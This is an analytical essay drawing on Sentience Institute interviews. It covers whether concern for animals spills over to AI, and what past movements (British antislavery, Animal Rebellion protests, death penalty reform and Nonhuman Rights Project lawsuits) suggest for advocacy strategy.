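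The following January, Wilks told Sentience Institute about a study with the opposite result. The psychologist Adam Waytz and colleagues had found that exposure to AI in the workplace increased prejudice. Wilks thought the difference depended on whom people see as outsiders. If robots are the outsiders, all humans belong to the same group. But if AI's arrival makes workers feel threatened and divides them, they may become more hostile to one another.

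This is a sensible way to reconcile the two studies, but it came after the results and could have explained almost any combination of them. A better test would keep the robots the same and vary only whether they threatened people's jobs. As the guests described them, neither finding shows whether people became more or less concerned for the robots.

### From animals to AI

Wilks nevertheless expected concern for animals and concern for AI to go together, with whatever makes people care more about animals probably making them care more about artificial beings too. Wilks thought that most of the traits that win concern for an animal would also win it for a machine, and that friendly contact would too. People who care about one kind of distant being also tend to care about others, although some rank animals above human outgroups.

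Concern would be harder to extend to AI, though. Unlike even an unusually clever dog, an AI is not made of the same stuff as people. People also look for reasons not to care when caring would mean giving something up, as meat-eaters do when they play down animals' minds, and it is much easier to doubt that a machine can feel than that a pig can.

Dello-Iacovo wondered whether people would also object to digital minds for being unnatural. Wilks thought they probably would. People often prefer a natural product to a synthetic one even when told that the two are identical, apparently because they don't believe it. In one of Wilks's studies, children as young as five overwhelmingly preferred an apple from a tree to one made in a laboratory. But Wilks noted that objections to unnaturalness mostly concern things that enter the body, such as food and medicine. An AI doesn't enter the body, so it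 might avoid some of the suspicion.

The research on children that Wilks described gives this hunch a little support. Children grant robots more moral worth than adults do, even though they already prefer natural food at age five. That combination would be hard to explain if they disliked unnatural things in general. Young children are also more generous than adults towards animals, robots and faraway strangers, which suggests that concern for different kinds of outsiders has a common source.

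Another possible explanation is that children apply the same moral standard as adults but believe robots have more feelings to protect. Wilks found that children who see robots as more humanlike also show them more moral concern. This explanation doesn't fit the results for dogs and pigs as well, because children and adults largely agreed about what those animals could feel and still chose differently.

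Dello-Iacovo told Wilks that in Sentience Institute's survey research, belief in animism, the idea that objects can have spirits, strongly predicted positive attitudes towards digital minds. Wilks guessed that this reflected a readiness to see minds in things. That may help explain who would accept a sentient AI, but it does not show that people who came to care more about animals would then care more about AI. Testing that would require an experiment that raises people's concern for animals and then measures their concern for AI, and Wilks cited none.

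Concern for one group could also reduce concern for others, a worry about dilution that Dello-Iacovo raised with Wilks. Gray took it more seriously than Wilks did, and asked whether an owner who buys sweaters for a dog becomes more likely to walk past a homeless person. Gray would put a family with malaria ahead of a phone that seemed upset. Gray knew of research on compassion fatigue in caring professions, but not of a direct test of dilution.

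### Present animals or future machines

Harris had put the practical choice to Baumann in Sentience Institute's *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on moral circle expansion* (June 2021). Someone worried mainly about the suffering of artificial beings that do not exist yet could work on those beings directly, or could work on groups at the present edge of the moral circle, such as farmed animals, and hope that the benefits reach machines later. The second approach depends on concern spreading from one group to another, while the first may be wasted if sentient machines never arrive.

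Baumann thought there was room for both but would move more resources towards wild animals, invertebrates and artificial sentience, because so few people worked on them. He thought it was very likely possible in principle to build a sentient machine, but he did not assume that anyone would. He compared it to building a skyscraper on top of Mount Everest, which is also possible in principle.

The case for starting early is that few people yet have a financial or political interest in the outcome. A small group might shape the first discussions or secure a lasting declaration on the treatment of artificial minds. But such a declaration might be irrelevant in a hundred years, and clumsy campaigning could put people off the subject. Baumann wondered whether the term "artificial sentience" made such beings sound too foreign, and was inclined to talk to academics first and the wider public later.

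It was also unclear who should do the work. Animal advocates who say they care about all sentient beings can hardly leave out artificial ones, but some people might react badly to the idea just because it came from the animal movement. Baumann was more confident that, in the meantime, animal advocates should focus more on institutions than on personal diets, and should present their case as an objection to ignoring any sentient being because of its species or what it is made of. This approach relies less on spillover than an ordinary campaign for hens does, because advocates state the general principle instead of leaving people to infer it. Advocates could test now, before any sentient machine exists, whether people who accept the principle for hens would also accept it for a machine.

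## What the guests draw from past social movements

Baumann's advice to put institutions ahead of personal diets is also one of the main lessons Harris drew from the history of social movements. One reason to study history is that an experiment can show whether a message changes attitudes for a fortnight, but not whether decades of campaigning will end an industry. Animal Charity Evaluators, a nonprofit that assesses animal charities, turned to history for a similar reason. When campaigners hope that a small first step will eventually lead to something very different, the early results are weak evidence of whether it will.

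### How a case study informs strategy

*Social Movement Case Studies Methodology* (Harris 2021) explains how Sentience Institute studies a social movement. A researcher writes a chronological history, drawing mostly on historians' work, and then separately considers which tactics probably helped to cause which changes. This separation lets readers accept the history even if they dispute the causal claims. The researcher also lists features that make the movement more or less like the movements seeking advice, such as how recent it is, how closely its beneficiaries resemble its audience, and whether the beneficiaries lead it themselves or depend on allies.

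By these criteria, some of the most famous movements are poor models for animal advocates. Harris left American civil rights, gay rights and Indian independence off the institute's priority list, partly because their beneficiaries led them. The American anti-abortion movement is a closer match because its supporters campaign for beings that cannot campaign for themselves. The institute studied the movement's tactics without endorsing its aims.

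A movement may win in spite of its tactics, so Harris treats success as only weak evidence that the tactics worked and looks for patterns that recur across movements. Some patterns don't recur. For example, the anti-abortion study suggested that a movement could gain substantial resources by allying with the leaders of a well-organised group, but when the institute later looked for the same pattern in the campaign against the American death penalty, it found that formal alliances with religious leaders may bring little support.

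*Key Lessons From Social Movement History* (Harris, 2021) compares only five completed studies by the institute and several by other researchers. With so few cases, possible explanations always outnumber the movements available to test them. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Social Movement Analysis* adds more cases, including environmentalism, which, like animal advocacy, depends on allies and asks consumers to change. But the organization has acknowledged that some of its studies neglected how animal advocacy interacts with other movements. Faunalytics' *Tactics From Social Movements* describes a larger effort that recorded the tactics of nearly 100 movements, but its researchers found little work that tests whether particular tactics succeed.

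Movements for artificial beings are even harder to match with a precedent. The first feature on Harris's list is a clear group of beneficiaries, but nobody knows which machines, if any, will be sentient. *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* nevertheless advises these movements to work on their credibility first.

### Sugar, petitions and the end of British slavery

The institute's first case study, *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017), follows the campaign from the founding of the Abolition Committee in 1787 to Parliament's ban on the slave trade in 1807 and its vote to end slavery in 1833. One of the study's firmest conclusions is that animal advocates should put political campaigns ahead of efforts to change what individuals buy.

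A boycott of sugar from the West Indies peaked in 1792. Only about 4–6% of the population took part, but because wealthy households bought much of the sugar, sales fell by a third to a half. The losses did not last, and the slave trade continued for another 15 years. In the United States, a "free produce" movement asked people to avoid everything slaves had made, and after two decades its own advocates considered it fairly ineffective.

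The political campaign did better. Before the 1832 election, British campaigners asked every parliamentary candidate to support emancipation, and around 200 pledged to. About one adult in seven signed a petition. In 1833 the House of Commons voted for emancipation by 206 to 89. Anthis and Anthis call the whole history "relatively strong evidence against an emphasis on consumer change".

That seems a little too firm. The boycott did not end slavery by itself, but Anthis and Anthis think it helped build the movement, and nobody knows how the political campaign would have fared without it. The boycott also took little effort away from politics, because most of the boycotters were women, who could not vote. Anthis and Anthis also acknowledge that people today eat animal products several times a day, which might make consumer campaigns more effective than they were against sugar. The history supports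 using a boycott to help a political campaign, but it can't show how an animal charity should divide its budget.

Slaves could also speak for themselves and revolt. Animals can do neither, though allies can speak for them. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, wrote a bestselling autobiography and toured Britain to speak about slavery. The slaves of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, won their freedom by force in 1804. Anthis and Anthis reply that the British public heard about slavery mostly from white observers, and that the unsuccessful rebellions seem to have done little to bring about abolition. But they also report that a vice admiral and a senior Colonial Office official urged emancipation because they feared more revolts, and that this fear may have hastened the final vote.

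### Mass protest and polarisation

Kassam was more willing to learn from movements that people led on their own behalf. In Sentience Institute's *Laila Kassam of Animal Think Tank on popular protest movements, mass arrests* (2020), she described social change as the work of several kinds of organisation. Some persuade individuals, for example to become vegan, some build alternatives such as animal sanctuaries, and others put pressure on governments and companies. Kassam thought Britain's animal movement lacked mass protest. To address this, Animal Think Tank had helped start Animal Rebellion, which used civil disobedience to demand a plant-based food system.

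Much of the theory comes from *This Is an Uprising*, a book by Mark and Paul Engler. Activists escalate nonviolent action in the hope of creating an event that seizes public attention, as the arrest of Rosa Parks did. Newcomers then rush to join. To keep them after the excitement fades, the movement trains them and helps them form small groups that can act on their own. With more active supporters, the movement can escalate again.

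Harris asked why a movement that needs public support would choose actions that divide the public. Kassam answered that a dramatic action makes people take sides, which helps if more of them move towards the cause than away from it. She thought this worked best when much of the public was already sympathetic and could identify with the activists. Harris suggested judging a protest by its effect on average opinion, so one that raises average support from five out of ten to six has succeeded even if some people fall to four.

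Neither knew that average for the protests they discussed. After its October 2019 protests, Animal Rebellion counted over 300 articles and interviews but lacked the resources to analyse them properly. One activist, arrested while dressed as broccoli, appeared on national television with the presenter Piers Morgan. Kassam found the interview "quite cringe-worthy" but considered the stunt a success because local newspapers had printed several paragraphs of the group's case for plant-based food. Harris wondered whether viewers would remember the argument or just the costume.

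Arrests raised the same difficulty. Kassam said they could win sympathy and make activists less afraid, and that they had become a badge of honour in Otpor, the Serbian student movement against Slobodan Milošević. Harris cited four anti-abortion activists in St Louis who were sentenced to between 225 and 314 days in jail. Almost two years then passed before another group formed. Kassam pointed out that Extinction Rebellion, the climate movement to which Animal Rebellion belonged, asked people to risk fines for blocking roads, a much smaller sacrifice. But she agreed that nobody knew how many people the arrests had put off.

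The theory's examples were also mostly famous successes, including American civil rights and Indian independence. When Harris asked whether the lessons of these movements applied to animal advocacy, Kassam said "perhaps we're overly confident". She still thought every movement needs to change public opinion, and that her group could learn the rest through experience.

A more systematic study also proved hard to apply. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan had found that no campaign in their data failed once 3.5% of the population took an active and sustained part. Harris noted that vegetarians may already make up about that share. Kassam thought the figure was a sign of much wider passive support, which would make it a poor target in itself. Harris later said that Extinction Rebellion's co-founder Roger Hallam had cited history to argue that successful civil resistance campaigns last three to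 six months. After three years of on-and-off protests, the group had arguably achieved one of its three goals.

The antislavery study supports the opposite view, but not conclusively. Anthis and Anthis say in their summary that dramatic protest "might not be effective" before a goal has broad support, but their detailed advice is not to do it. Their evidence is that early Quaker demonstrators became outcasts and that Parliament banned the slave trade without public demonstrations. Sentience Institute warns that its review of confrontational tactics "will not satisfy any desire for scientific proof".

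Harris suggested experiments in which people read about different protests, and researchers have since published several. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme tactics reduced support for the movements using them, including an animal rights movement. In experiments on animal rights and climate published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that a faction with radical tactics increased support for a moderate faction in the same movement. Markus Ostarek and colleagues reported in 2024 that, after Just Stop Oil blocked a British motorway, people who became more aware of the group also tended to become more supportive of the more moderate Friends of the Earth.

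These results are more consistent with Kassam's view that different organisations help one another than with the hope that disruptive activists will win sympathy for themselves. But they mostly cover attitudes soon after people hear about a protest, and do not show whether the protest changes a law.

### Sudden change and the death penalty

Baumgartner was less sure than Kassam that public opinion has to change first. In Sentience Institute's *Frank Baumgartner of UNC-Chapel Hill on policy dynamics, lobbying, and issue framing* (2020), he explained the theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which policy stays stable for long periods and then changes abruptly.

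The stability comes from negative feedback. Officials and industries that benefit from a policy defend it, and a widely accepted view of the issue helps them. When pressure for change grows, they push back, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a house gets cold. Occasionally a new view of the issue takes hold and the feedback becomes positive. Critical news coverage attracts politicians, their interest brings more coverage, and each change makes the next one easier. This can't last forever, but it may go on long enough to break up the institutions that protected the old policy. New institutions then form around a different policy.

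Baumgartner's example was the death penalty in the United States. Americans had long argued in religious terms about whether justice demanded an eye for an eye, and few gave up beliefs about justice that they had learned in church as children. Then campaigners began to talk about the risk of executing an innocent person, which could horrify even people who believed that murderers deserved to die. Courts had always made mistakes, as the Salem witch trials showed, but mistakes had not been central to the debate. *The Decline of the Death Penalty and the Discovery of Innocence*, by Baumgartner, Suzanna De Boef and Amber Boydstun, connects that decline to the new focus on innocence.

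The example fits moral circle expansion poorly, because the new argument relied on the concern people already had for the innocent, not on greater concern for murderers. An animal campaign that worked the same way might change the law without changing how much people care about animals.

Harris asked whether the theory favours a ban on factory farming over smaller reforms such as a ban on battery cages. Baumgartner said that campaigners who change how people understand an issue can achieve much more than those who accept the current view. But he could not predict when a sudden change would come, any more than a geologist can predict the date of an earthquake. His theory is a reason to have a radical proposal ready, but not a reason to refuse small reforms in the meantime. Anthis and Anthis recommend a middle course modelled on the slave trade ban. The reform would be large enough to shrink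 the industry but easier for the public to accept than abolition.

Harris also cited one of Baumgartner's own lobbying studies, in which about 41% of the issues saw some policy change within four years, but only 4% of those involved a change in framing. Baumgartner replied that a study of many issues over a short period will mostly find stability, because dramatic changes are rare. That explains why reframing was uncommon, but most ordinary policy changes still happen without it, so campaigners with a modest goal may not need to change how the public sees the issue.

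Baumgartner accepted that the nine issues in his early book with Bryan Jones, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, were not a random sample. Later work covered far more, and in the University of Texas at Austin's *Dr. Derek Epp on Collective Decision Making*, Epp describes the same pattern of long stability and occasional upheaval across the entire US federal budget. The pattern is therefore unlikely to result only from Baumgartner's choice of examples, though the budget data can't show that reframing caused the upheavals.

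Public opinion sometimes follows a change in the law. Baumgartner said that political elites had abolished the death penalty in several European countries without the backing of a mass movement, and that most people later came to accept it. Harris had told Schneider that the opposite happened in the United States, where public support for the death penalty rose and state legislators moved to restore it after the Supreme Court halted executions in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972).

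### Chimpanzees and elephants in court

Schneider's organisation, the Nonhuman Rights Project, also risked getting ahead of public opinion. In December 2013 it filed its first lawsuits, on behalf of every chimpanzee it could find in New York State. It used habeas corpus, an old procedure by which a court can order a captor to justify holding someone. The procedure is available only to legal persons, and American law treats animals as things.

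Schneider told Sentience Institute that habeas corpus protects autonomy, which research had documented in chimpanzees and elephants. He also cited cases where habeas corpus had helped people the law did not fully recognise as persons, including slaves and Standing Bear, a Native American leader. His organisation used this history mainly for legal arguments.

Harris cited the law professor Maneesha Deckha's objection that such cases favour a few animals because they resemble humans. Schneider replied that autonomy should be enough for legal rights but need not be the only basis for them. Corporations and churches can be legal persons without being human, and legislators can grant rights on any grounds they choose. Schneider was not very worried about a backlash, because his organisation's polling found that about 51% of Americans already supported limited rights for some species.

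In December 2019 Schneider predicted that within five years an American jurisdiction would recognise animals as holders of rights for the first time, through "legislation, successful court cases or both". But in June 2022 New York's highest court ruled 5–2 that Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, could not use habeas corpus because it protects the liberty of human beings. In January 2025, just after the five years ended, the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar case for five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs.

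Legislation had a small success in September 2023, when the Californian city of Ojai passed an ordinance recognising elephants' right to bodily liberty. Schneider had described a similar plan to Harris, in which a city would protect one or two species and so encourage state laws. But he had expected a fight with a zoo that ended with the animals moving to a sanctuary, and Ojai had no captive elephants. He had said of a similar case, Florida's ban on keeping pigs in tight crates, that it met little resistance because the state had no real pig industry. A city had now passed the kind of law he predicted, but the courts still did not recognise any animal as a person.

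### Whether the circle has expanded at all

These lessons all assume that past movements widened the moral circle. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that this history leaves out the beings modern societies have stopped caring about. Branwen's examples include gods, ancestors and the dead, to whom people once had serious duties, as well as fetuses and prisoners. Branwen thinks the circle seems to have grown because people call each addition progress and explain each exclusion by saying that the excluded being doesn't exist or doesn't matter.

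The best reply is that a change in factual beliefs is different from a change in moral concern. Someone who stops leaving food for dead ancestors because the dead feel nothing has not become indifferent to anyone's suffering. This reply holds for gods and the dead if the new beliefs about them are right, but a person who wrongly denies that pigs feel pain could make the same argument. It also doesn't apply to prisoners, whose ability to suffer is not in doubt. Baumgartner told Harris that the United States went "way overboard" in its fear of crime in the 1980s and 1990s, and that life sentences without parole had left tens of thousands of people in prison in their sixties and seventies.

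The decline of slavery is much stronger evidence of expansion. Anthis and Anthis report that more than three-quarters of humanity may have lived in some form of bondage at the end of the 18th century, compared with less than a third of one per cent now. The record for animals is worse, because the number living on farms has grown along with their legal protection. Britain passed its first major law against cruelty to farm animals in 1822, when few people there farmed fish or raised birds for meat. Farmed animals now outnumber humans worldwide by at least 14 to one. Schneider saw some grounds for optimism in history but said that further expansion was "by no means inevitable".
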